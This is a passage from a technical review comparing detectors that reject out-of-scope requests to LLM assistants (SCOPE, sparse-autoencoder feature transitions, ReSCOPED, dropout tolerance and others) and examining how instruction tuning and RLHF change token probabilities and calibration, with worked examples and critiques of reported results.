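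Three rejections in a row are enough for an alarm, since 5.45 cubed is 162. Over a long stream, however, the evidence shrinks unless the gate rejects more than about 15% of requests, because below that rate the small decreases from accepted requests outweigh the large increases from rejected ones. A shop whose rejection rate doubled from 5% to 10% would usually get no alarm. An operator can detect smaller changes by replacing the 0.30 with a lower value.

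### The comparison on LLaMA2-7B

Li and colleagues compared their readout with the four classifier scores on LLaMA2-7B, and the table gives the AUROCs. Banking77 contains customer requests to a bank, sorted into 77 intents, of which 38 count as supported and 39 as unsupported.

| Score | Trained on unsupported examples | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups | CLINC banking | CLINC travel | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
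| Mahalanobis | no | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Cosine | no | 0.996 | 0.866 | 0.534 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| MSP | no | 0.636 | 0.799 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.468 |
| Energy | no | 0.560 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.920 | 0.418 |
| Directional readout | yes | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| Linear readout | yes | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

The Mahalanobis distance is nearly perfect when the unsupported texts come from another domain, as in the earlier LLaMA experiments, but does much worse on intents. MSP and energy are weak on film reviews, fairly good on the two CLINC150 domains and no better than chance on Banking77. An operator would need to know what kind of request to expect to choose among these scores. The cosine and energy results for Banking77 match to four decimal places, as do their error rates, so one of them is probably a copying error.

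The linear readout easily outperforms the older scores on the intent data, but its training set includes unsupported requests, so it can learn which features distinguish them from supported ones. The older scores lack these examples and either count every deviation from the reference as evidence that a request is unsupported or rely on the model's own probabilities. The comparison therefore does not show that a linear readout would beat the Mahalanobis distance if both used the same information. The directional readout also uses unsupported examples but barely improves on the Mahalanobis distance for Banking77 (0.700 against 0.671), so the examples help only if the readout is flexible enough to use them.

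To catch 95% of unsupported Banking77 requests, even the linear readout would have to reject 18% of the supported ones. The Mahalanobis distance would have to reject 83%.

### Unseen requests and reworded ones

An operator can collect some unsupported requests but cannot anticipate all of them. Li and colleagues therefore ran six tests, setting the gate's threshold with supported requests only. In some tests, the unsupported requests came from a different source than the training examples. The table compares the linear readout with a Mahalanobis distance at the same selected layer. "Rejected" is the share of test texts whose scores exceeded the conformal threshold, which was set to target a 5% false rejection rate.

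| Supported | Test texts | Linear AUROC | Linear rejected | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences from a translation dataset | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
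| 38 banking intents | Paraphrases with supported intents | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

In the second row, the Mahalanobis distance has a decent AUROC but rejects nothing. To see how this can happen, suppose 80% of newsgroup posts have a distance of 1, the other 20% have a distance of 10, and all sentence pairs have a distance of 5. The AUROC is 0.8, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the posts must be at least 10, so every sentence pair passes. The same can happen in a real service that supports a varied set of requests.

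The linear readout was trained on short questions and then tested on rejecting sentence pairs. It rejected 40% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across random splits, so its success on a new kind of unsupported text depended heavily on the training sample.

The linear readout's score of 0.45 on the Banking77 split in the fourth row is hard to reconcile with its 0.958 in the first comparison. According to the description of the tests, the training examples came from the unsupported Banking77 intents, so the readout should have done well again. If it had instead learned to separate banking requests from newsgroup posts, as it did for the paraphrase test, its score should be near 0.5, because that distinction is unrelated to individual intents. A different model may also account for part of the drop. Until someone repeats the experiment, 0.958 is best read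 as the result for a gate trained on examples of the kinds of request it must reject.

The paraphrase test separates unfamiliar wording from requests outside the service. Li and colleagues had a language model reword 500 requests that the bank supports, without changing their intent. The Mahalanobis distance rejected all of them, and a nearest-neighbour distance rejected 73%. These scores detected the change in wording well, but as service gates they would have turned away customers with supported requests. The linear readout rejected 13%, still more than twice the 5% target. The conformal guarantee does not apply, because the reworded requests do not come from the same population as the calibration requests. Customers may vary their wording less systematically than a language model does, so real traffic might cause fewer false rejections.

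An alarm from the sequential test is good evidence that the traffic has changed, but it doesn't mean that the gate can identify the unsupported requests. On the other banking intents, the test raised an alarm in 76% of runs with the Mahalanobis distance, even though the gate caught only 18% of the unsupported requests.

Li and colleagues repeated the tests with the linear readout on seven models from five families. All seven separated film reviews from translation sentences almost perfectly but did much worse at separating banking intents. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model generally did better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The paper describes only its three Qwen2.5 models as instruction-tuned, and its LLaMA2, Mistral, OLMo-2 and Falcon checkpoints have the names of base models. It does not compare any instruction-tuned model with its own base, so the differences between models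 cannot be attributed to instruction tuning.

### Why the cosine distance scored 0.53

The cosine AUROC of 0.53 on CLINC150 banking requests is far below the 0.89 to 0.96 that Liu and colleagues reported for frozen LLaMA models in 2023. Instruction tuning cannot explain the gap, because both studies used base models. The model version is also an unlikely cause, since LLaMA2-7B did slightly better than LLaMA-7B in the 2023 tests.

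The two studies may have split the data differently. In the 2023 study, the unsupported requests were other banking intents. SCOPE's description lists banking requests as the unsupported set for travel, but it lists no unsupported set for banking. If SCOPE took that set from another domain, its task should have been easier than the 2023 one and its score higher.

A more promising explanation is that the two papers may measure cosine similarity against different references. Liu and colleagues followed a method that compares a request with its nearest stored example. Li and colleagues do not define their reference, which could be the mean of all supported requests. Suppose supported requests point in two directions at right angles, one for card payments and one for loans, and an unsupported request lies midway between them. Its cosine similarity to the nearest supported request is 0.71, while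 a new supported request scores close to 1. Measured against the mean direction, the unsupported request scores 1.0 and the supported ones score only 0.71. In this example, switching the reference from the nearest request to the mean completely reverses a perfect ranking.

The choice of token may also matter. Liu and colleagues' template always ends with the same output marker, so every hidden state comes from the same token. SCOPE uses the last token of the input and does not describe a template. If it used no template, the last token was a question mark in some requests and a word in others, and cosine similarity may have reflected that difference more than differences in intent.

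MSP rose instead, from 0.72 for LLaMA-7B in 2023 to 0.89 for LLaMA2-7B in SCOPE. This suggests the two procedures differ in more than the cosine reference. Without a rerun of both procedures on the same split, neither cosine figure reliably estimates how well the score would separate intents in a new service.

### Detectors trained only on supported requests

SCOPE depends on unsupported examples, a practical weakness that several other groups have tried to avoid. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) models how a text's features change from layer to layer. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as company acquisitions.

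For each layer, Shaheen and Mendelson average the features over the tokens of a text, discard features that are common in all text, and keep the ten strongest. They then count how often, in supported texts, each feature at one layer occurs with each feature at the next. A new text gets a high alarm score if its pairs of features are rare in these counts. They compared this score with the likelihood ratio on Gemma 2 base models. The table gives AUROCs for the 2-billion-parameter model.

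| Supported texts | Unsupported texts | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | four other datasets | 0.917–0.985 | 0.998–0.999 |
| One news topic | the other three topics | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Five SNIPS intents | two other intents | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| CLINC150 intents | its unsupported requests | 0.739 | 0.866 |

Feature transitions do best on news topics, where the likelihood ratio does poorly, and worst on CLINC150, although the 9-billion-parameter model reaches 0.836 there. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the weaker results on CLINC150 to its 150 intents being more specific than the autoencoder's features. The breadth of the service may matter just as much, since requests about cars, money and travel together activate a wide range of features, so fewer combinations look unusual.

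The method also aims to explain its decisions. When Shaheen and Mendelson used business news as the supported topic, the technology articles it accepted were mostly about earnings and acquisitions, so these errors were partly due to the dataset's labels. The feature descriptions are less convincing. One feature that was active in an article about Microsoft's messaging software was described as "terms related to electron interactions and superconductivity". The choice of which feature pairs to show is also odd. The method picks those with the lowest probability, but these pairs raise the alarm score, so they cannot explain why it was low.

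Barkley and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate density model improves on a single Gaussian. Their detector, ReSCOPED, is unrelated to SCOPE. It trains a diffusion model with 8 million parameters to remove noise from the hidden states of supported texts. From this model they estimate the gradient s of the log-density at a new hidden state and the curvature κ of the log-density around it, then compute

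```
T = ||s||² / κ
```

For a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the gradient at z is −z and the curvature is d, so T equals ||z||²/d. T is close to 1 for typical samples. It is 0 at z = 0, the point of highest density, so that point counts as atypical, like the series of 100 heads from the biased coin. Hidden states are not Gaussian, so the detector estimates the usual range of T from supported texts and flags values that are rare among them.

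On CLINC150 with the larger model, Qwen3-4B, the more complex ReSCOPED did no better than the Mahalanobis distance (AUROC 0.900 against 0.903). With film reviews as the reference and the smallest Qwen3 model, it did far worse (0.764 against 0.939). Barkley and colleagues conclude that the quality of the hidden states matters more than the choice of detector. These results fit that conclusion, but the study compared only two detectors.

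Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, measure how easily a specialised model changes its answer when some of its neurons are switched off. They hypothesise that such a model stores its specialist knowledge redundantly, so its answer to a familiar question should withstand the loss of more neurons. After the model answers a question, they find the most active neurons in one layer and switch off more and more of them. The model answers again after each step, and GPT-4o judges whether the meaning has changed. The share of neurons switched off at the first change is the dropout tolerance, and a low tolerance indicates an OOD question.

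The method uses conformal calibration to compute a p-value for each new question. If two of 99 calibration questions look at least as unusual as the new one, its p-value is (2 + 1)/100 = 0.03. Rejecting questions with p-values below 0.05 keeps the false rejection rate at or below 5%. Gupta and colleagues compute p-values at three layers and combine them. One of their rules doubles the average, so p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become 0.04. The doubling keeps the 5% limit valid even though the three p-values come from the same model and are probably correlated.

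Gupta and colleagues tested MentaLLaMA-chat-7B, an instruction-following model for mental-health analysis, and EYE-LLaMA, a model for questions about eye disease. Their method's AUROC was 2% to 37% higher than the baselines', but all the baselines were simpler versions of the same method, such as one that uses a single layer. The results therefore show that combining layers helps, but not whether dropout tolerance is better than MSP or a Mahalanobis distance. For MentaLLaMA, the false alarm rate exceeded its limit at some of the looser settings. They suspect that the calibration data did not represent the training data well enough.

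### Gates that work on text

Many operators can reach their assistant only through an interface that returns text. They can still use a separate embedding model to turn each request into a vector and compute its distance from a reference set. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for safety, with about 40,000 harmless prompts as the reference set and harmful prompts as OOD.

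One detector embeds every prompt with three public models. With each model, it computes four numbers that describe how the prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the reference prompts, then it fits a density model to the resulting twelve numbers. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful texts, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts on OffensEval and 3.5% on the Davidson dataset. The best competing methods wrongly flagged 75.2% and 61.7%, respectively. Even a plain Mahalanobis distance between embeddings had an AUROC of 0.944 in a preliminary test with toxic text.

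These margins may partly reflect the type of text. OffensEval and the Davidson dataset contain tweets, whereas the harmless examples are instructions and questions written for assistants. A detector could separate the two by recognising tweets, and might then count a friendly tweet as harmful. Ganguly and colleagues also report fewer wrongly blocked prompts on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the type of text probably does not fully explain the margins. As the paper defines them, two of the four numbers also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so a service that receives prompts one at a time would need to substitute a fixed batch.

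If the reference is a set of general-purpose instructions, the detector would probably accept the limerick request that the bank wants to reject. An operator could use its own supported requests as the reference instead, but the paraphrase test with SCOPE suggests that a distance-based detector might then also reject supported requests that are worded unusually.

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) scores the assistant's answer together with the prompt, because a prompt can look harmless while the answer reveals what the prompt was asking for. The detector is trained on synthetic examples. On three safety benchmarks, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by as much as 6.3 points over earlier OOD methods, from 0.871 to 0.934. The assistant has to write an answer before the detector can score the request, so rejecting a request saves no computation.

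Developers can also describe the scope in words. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a small classifier for most requests. When the hidden state of a request is hard to reconstruct from those of the training examples, they pass the request to Llama 3.1-8B, along with descriptions of the three most likely intents. The larger model picks one of these intents or answers that the request is out of scope. To teach it to refuse, they train it on supported requests paired with three wrong intents and labeled out of scope, so they don't have to collect real unsupported requests.

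The test used 6,492 requests from a deployed dialogue service with 42 intents. When the fine-tuned Llama model handled every request, it rejected 69.8% of the unsupported ones, up from 40.3% without fine-tuning. But its precision was only 0.508, so almost half of the requests it rejected were supported. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common unsupported requests are. If 20 of 1,000 requests are unsupported, a detector that rejects 90% of them and 5% of the rest will reject 18 unsupported requests and 49 supported ones.

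### Access and cost

The table lists what an operator needs in order to run each gate.

| Gate | Access to a model | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE (Li and colleagues) | hidden states | supported and unsupported requests |
| Feature transitions (Shaheen and Mendelson) | hidden states at many layers, and a sparse autoencoder for each | supported requests |
| ReSCOPED (Barkley and colleagues) | hidden states | supported requests |
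| Dropout tolerance (Gupta and colleagues) | control over individual neurons, and a second model as judge | supported requests |
| Neighbourhood overlap (Ganguly and colleagues) | text, and outside embedding models | harmless prompts |
| PROOD (Tint) | text of prompt and answer | synthetic examples |
| Classifier with Llama (Zaera and colleagues) | text, and two models the operator runs itself | supported requests with intent labels |

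The older output scores require more access to the model than methods that use only its text, but less than methods that use its hidden states. MSP needs only the log-probability of the most likely next token, which some commercial interfaces return. The likelihood ratio needs the log-probabilities of the request's own tokens under two models, and energy needs the raw logits.

The methods differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they require. Dropout tolerance needs many complete answers per request, plus a call to GPT-4o for each comparison. ReSCOPED adds 5.4 milliseconds on Qwen3-4B and can run before the model generates its first token. Li and colleagues measured a forward pass of 9.6 milliseconds, to which the linear readout added 1.5% and the Mahalanobis distance 3.6%.

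SCOPE may still be usable when an assistant's hidden states are inaccessible. Whether the shop handles returns doesn't depend on which model writes the answer, so the shop could run the gate on a small open model and forward only the accepted requests to a closed assistant. The gate would add one forward pass per request.

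## How instruction tuning and RLHF change token probabilities

An operator can also score requests with the assistant's own probabilities instead of using a separate gate, but post-training changes these probabilities. Researchers have mostly studied this change by comparing an assistant's confidence with how often it is right. This work concerns wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs, but it still matters for OOD detection because MSP, perplexity and token entropy all use the same probabilities.

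### The distribution RLHF aims for

The usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, is

```
average of r(x, y)  -  β · KL(π, π_ref)
```

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and a larger β makes such movement more costly. If π could take any form, the best distribution would be

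```
π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO relies on the same relation. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write the reward implied by a DPO model as β · log(π / π_ref), which is this formula solved for r, without the term for Z(x).

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 0.5. If the first answer's reward is 1 higher than the second's, its weight grows by a factor of exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, from 0.6 to 4.43. Dividing by the new total of 4.83 gives the first answer a new probability of 0.917. The table shows this case and two others.

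| Reward | First answer | Second answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.67 |
| 1 higher for the first | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| 1 higher for the second | 0.169 | 0.831 | 0.45 |

A tuned probability therefore depends on both how likely the answer was under the starting model and how well the reward model scored it. Someone who sees only the 0.917 cannot separate the two, because the starting model may have given the answer 0.6 before the reward raised it, or it may have already given 0.917, with equal rewards for both answers. The reward may also reflect tone, length or format, which are weak evidence of whether the input is familiar or the answer correct.

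The formula for whole answers also determines the probability of each token. The optimal probability of the next token is proportional to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the completions the starting model might write after it. A friendly opening word can become very probable because answers that begin with it tend to earn high rewards, even if the facts that follow are uncertain. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the formula gives the direction of the change but not its exact size.

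Instruction tuning has no reward term and still fits the model's probabilities to frequencies in its training data. But the dataset is small and usually contains one answer per instruction, and the model trains on it several times, so the model can become very confident in answers that resemble the examples.

### Measuring the change

A model is well calibrated if its answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures deviations from this. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, then compare the accuracy and average confidence in each bin:

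```
ECE = Σ_m  (n_m / N) · | accuracy_m - confidence_m |
```

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.917 and 60 of them are right, the ECE for these answers is 0.317.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) uses ten bins with the same number of predictions in each, while *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2023) uses ten bins of equal width. ECE values are therefore comparable within a paper but only roughly between papers.

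### Early evidence from RLHF models

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, provided that the prompt listed the options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because even the 52B model chose it too rarely. Operators who plan to list the supported intents in a prompt and add a rejection option may have the same problem.

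Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they call a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They attribute the miscalibration to reinforcement learning, which concentrates probability on the behaviours with the highest reward. They warn that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

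Under the formula for the optimum, a single temperature can reverse the tuning exactly if the reward equals c · log π_ref(y | x). The tuned distribution is then the starting distribution raised to the power 1 + c/β, and dividing the logits by that power restores the original. A temperature of 2.5 would reverse training with c/β equal to 1.5, in which answers earned higher rewards the more likely they already were. The result for the three evaluations suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities of the options. Kadavath and colleagues also mention that RLHF models had scored about the same on a test of gender bias as a base model at a lower temperature, which is consistent with this sharpening.

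With other rewards, no single temperature restores the original probabilities for every prompt. In the example with two answers, restoring 0.6 from 0.917 requires a temperature of 5.9, but with starting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the same reward gap, it requires 2.4. When the reward reverses which answer is more likely, no temperature works, because dividing logits by a positive number never changes their order.

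OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) documented the effect of RLHF on the model's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

### Asking for a confidence instead

Many commercial interfaces hide token probabilities, but any assistant can be asked to state its confidence as a number. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) first confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's log-probabilities. They then compared two measures of an RLHF model's confidence. The first is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common answer, which estimates the model's probability for that answer. The second is verbalised confidence, the probability the model writes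 when asked for one. The table shows results for trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, verbalised | Area, sampled | Area, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

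"Area" is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where coverage is the share of questions the system answers when it skips the least confident ones. Like AUROC, it is higher when a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, but it also rises with overall accuracy.

Verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than the sampled probabilities for all five models, but it also had a smaller area for three of them. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the ECE more than halved, while the area dropped from 0.865 to 0.793. An operator who wants to withhold the least reliable answers would have done better with the sampled probabilities. Part of the drop may come from a difference in accuracy, because the two methods can produce different answers.

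Asking for several guesses often improved calibration. With GPT-3.5 on science questions, the ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four, compared with 0.256 for sampled probabilities. Calibration remained poor on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where GPT-4's verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.350, or 0.198 with four guesses. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current assistants.

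### When instruction tuning does the damage

Zhu and colleagues measured LLaMA-7B's calibration through instruction tuning and RLHF. They tested it on ordinary next-token prediction, on the first token of names in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For instruction tuning, they used equal-sized samples of either Alpaca, whose examples come from an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, whose examples come from volunteers.

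Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and longer tuning did more damage. Training all the weights on Alpaca did the most harm, while OpenAssistant did less. On MMLU, the first pass through OpenAssistant improved calibration, perhaps because the model got better at following the format, but later passes reversed the gain. Using LoRA instead of training all the weights greatly reduced the damage.

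Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's examples are too similar to one another. Its developers generated 52,000 examples from only 175 seed tasks, and a plot of the answers' embeddings shows dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's answers are more evenly spread. Size and repetition probably affect calibration too, since longer training on a large, varied corpus improved it in Zhu and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

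RLHF on top of the Alpaca model did not significantly worsen calibration further, even after three passes. However, this model was already the worst-calibrated of the instruction-tuned models in the study, and the RLHF stage also used LoRA, which had limited the damage during instruction tuning. A light round of RLHF therefore need not add to the miscalibration from instruction tuning, but the much heavier training behind a commercial assistant could still do so.

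These limits also explain most of the apparent conflict with the other studies. Llama-2-70B-Chat was trained with both instruction tuning and RLHF, so comparing it with its base model doesn't show which stage harmed calibration. Kadavath and colleagues trained much larger models, with a different reward and different data. These results could all be true if calibration gets worse whenever training pushes a model towards a narrow set of answers, whether by repeated examples or rewards.

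### Rewards for sounding confident

Leng and colleagues studied verbalised confidence, which reinforcement learning can change without changing the model's probabilities for the answer itself. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and attached random confidence scores. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently rated the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 above the copy with 0 to 3, for bad answers as well as good ones.

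According to the formula, such a reward makes "Confidence: 9" more probable than "Confidence: 3" even after a wrong answer. Leng and colleagues also found that models preference-tuned with PPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF) or DPO mostly stated high confidence, while the instruction-tuned versions they started from gave a wider range of scores.

The paper says that PPO worsened calibration, but its results are mixed. With Llama3-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and prompting style. With Mistral-7B and direct answers, it rose on 5 of 6 datasets, each time by less than 0.02.

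The ECE can fall even as a model becomes more confident. When Llama3-8B wrote out its reasoning on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), PPO raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every level, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence must have risen from about 0.985 to 0.996, and the ECE fell because accuracy rose more. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones stayed close to chance (0.514 before and 0.523 after), as expected when nearly every answer has the same confidence.

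Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO. One gives the reward model further training so that it favours high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adds

```
2 · (reward - running average of rewards) · (stated confidence - 0.5)
```

to the reward. An answer that earns 1 more than the running average gains 0.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it states 0.1. For an answer that earns 1 less than average, the signs reverse. Both methods generally lowered the ECE, but the signal is only as good as the reward model's judgement of quality, because neither method checks whether an answer is true.

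### Fine-tuning a model back towards calibration

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace poor calibration to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that matched their preferences would give A 70% of the two answers' combined probability, but a preference-tuned model often gives it far more. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

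They tested Vicuna-7B, which they classify as an RLHF model, and three models tuned with DPO. For the repair, they used 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. The table gives the ECE first on other questions from these datasets, then on a fourth dataset.

| Model | After preference tuning | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
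| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning worked better than temperature scaling on all four models when the questions came from the same datasets as the repair data. On the fourth dataset, fine-tuning was clearly better for two models, while temperature scaling did as well or slightly better for the other two. Fine-tuning also slightly raised accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do.

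Despite its name, the method in the last column trains only on the correct letter, with ordinary cross-entropy. Xiao and colleagues tried adding a term that penalises calibration error directly, but it made little difference here, so they report the version without it. This result supports the contrast between cross-entropy training and preference tuning. Cross-entropy pulls probabilities back towards the frequency of correct answers, and a modest amount can undo some of the effect of preference tuning.

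A second version of the repair added training on the text of the questions and kept the calibration penalty. For the Llama model, accuracy on the training datasets rose from 62.3% to 83.4%, but the ECE was higher, at 0.090. Accuracy on the fourth dataset rose by less than two points, so most of the gain was probably specific to the datasets used for the repair.

Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, so their baseline is not typical of all assistants. In their tests, the official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated. They also tested only multiple-choice questions, where an answer is a single letter.

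### Calibration of meanings

For free text, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a meaning in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample several answers to a question and use another language model to reduce each one to a short form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Semantic confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. They then check whether, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

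Base models were well calibrated in this sense across several question-answering datasets, provided that they answered in a word or a sentence. Next-token training does not explicitly target meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that miscalibration would leave an easy way to reduce the loss. For example, if a model gives its top answer to two-choice questions a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, so training should make this correction if it is easy to learn.

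This adjustment to token probabilities is easy to learn only if the model can work out, before its first token, how likely each answer is, because it needs that information to decide which tokens to make less probable. When the model writes out a chain of reasoning first, its eventual answer may be hard to predict at the start, and the argument no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues rigorously prove one step of the argument, the link between calibration and the absence of easy improvements. For the other steps, they prove weaker versions and rely on experiments.

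The experiments cover models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from several families. Only base models giving short answers were reliably well calibrated. Base models that reasoned first were not, and neither were instruction-tuned models, whether they answered with a word, a sentence or a chain of reasoning. An instruction-tuned assistant that reasons before it answers differs from the well-calibrated models in both respects. It could still be well calibrated, but under the theory, next-token training is no longer a reason to expect that.

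### Rewards for verifiably correct answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. This removes the reward model's bias towards confident or pleasant answers, but rewarding correctness does not by itself produce calibrated probabilities.

Suppose 100 questions look alike to the model, answer A is right for 60 of them and answer B for 40, and a correct answer earns 1. On average, A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.4. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best strategy is to give A a probability of 1.0. With the penalty, starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a β of 0.1, the optimal probability of A is 0.917, as in the first example, because the reward gap of 0.2 divided by 0.1 is again 2. Cross-entropy would have kept the probability at 0.6, the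 calibrated value.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a remedy that adds calibration to the reward. The model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and a judge compares them with the correct answer and with one another. The reward favours correct answers and discourages agreement on wrong ones, so that the level of agreement helps indicate whether an answer is correct. Unlike Leng and colleagues' methods, this needs known correct answers, but it does not require the model to state a confidence.

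It is hard to tell how much of this applies to current commercial assistants. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result, and note that most existing benchmarks already provide what is needed to compute one.

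### Calibration and ranking

A detector with a threshold needs scores that rank inputs correctly, whereas calibration measures how closely confidence values match accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on the calibration penalty alone, it ended up guessing among four options, with an accuracy of 25% and an ECE near zero.

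Improving a model's calibration can worsen how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On science questions with direct answers, Leng and colleagues' retrained reward model lowered the expected calibration error of Llama3-8B from 0.068 under ordinary PPO to 0.027, but the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones also fell, from 0.651 to 0.612.

Predicted probabilities can also rank questions well when they are poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52B model on trivia questions alone to predict whether it could answer a question. On arithmetic problems, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of 0.194. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042.

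Any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves AUROC unchanged. If post-training only raised confidences through such a transformation, an operator would just need to choose a new threshold. Keeping the old one could fail badly. For example, a threshold of 0.8 flags an answer with a confidence of 0.6, but not the same answer after post-training raises its confidence to 0.917.

A temperature does not always preserve the order. It acts on the logits before softmax, and with more than two options it can change which of two inputs has the higher MSP:

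| Logits | MSP at temperature 1 | MSP at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, −10) | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.691 | 0.909 |

Suppose one input has a single close alternative to its top option, a second input has two more distant alternatives, and the first has the higher maximum softmax probability (MSP). Lowering the temperature shrinks the probabilities of distant alternatives proportionally more, so the second input can overtake the first. A temperature chosen to repair calibration can therefore raise or lower AUROC. With two options, MSP depends only on the gap between their logits, so using the same temperature for all inputs preserves their order.

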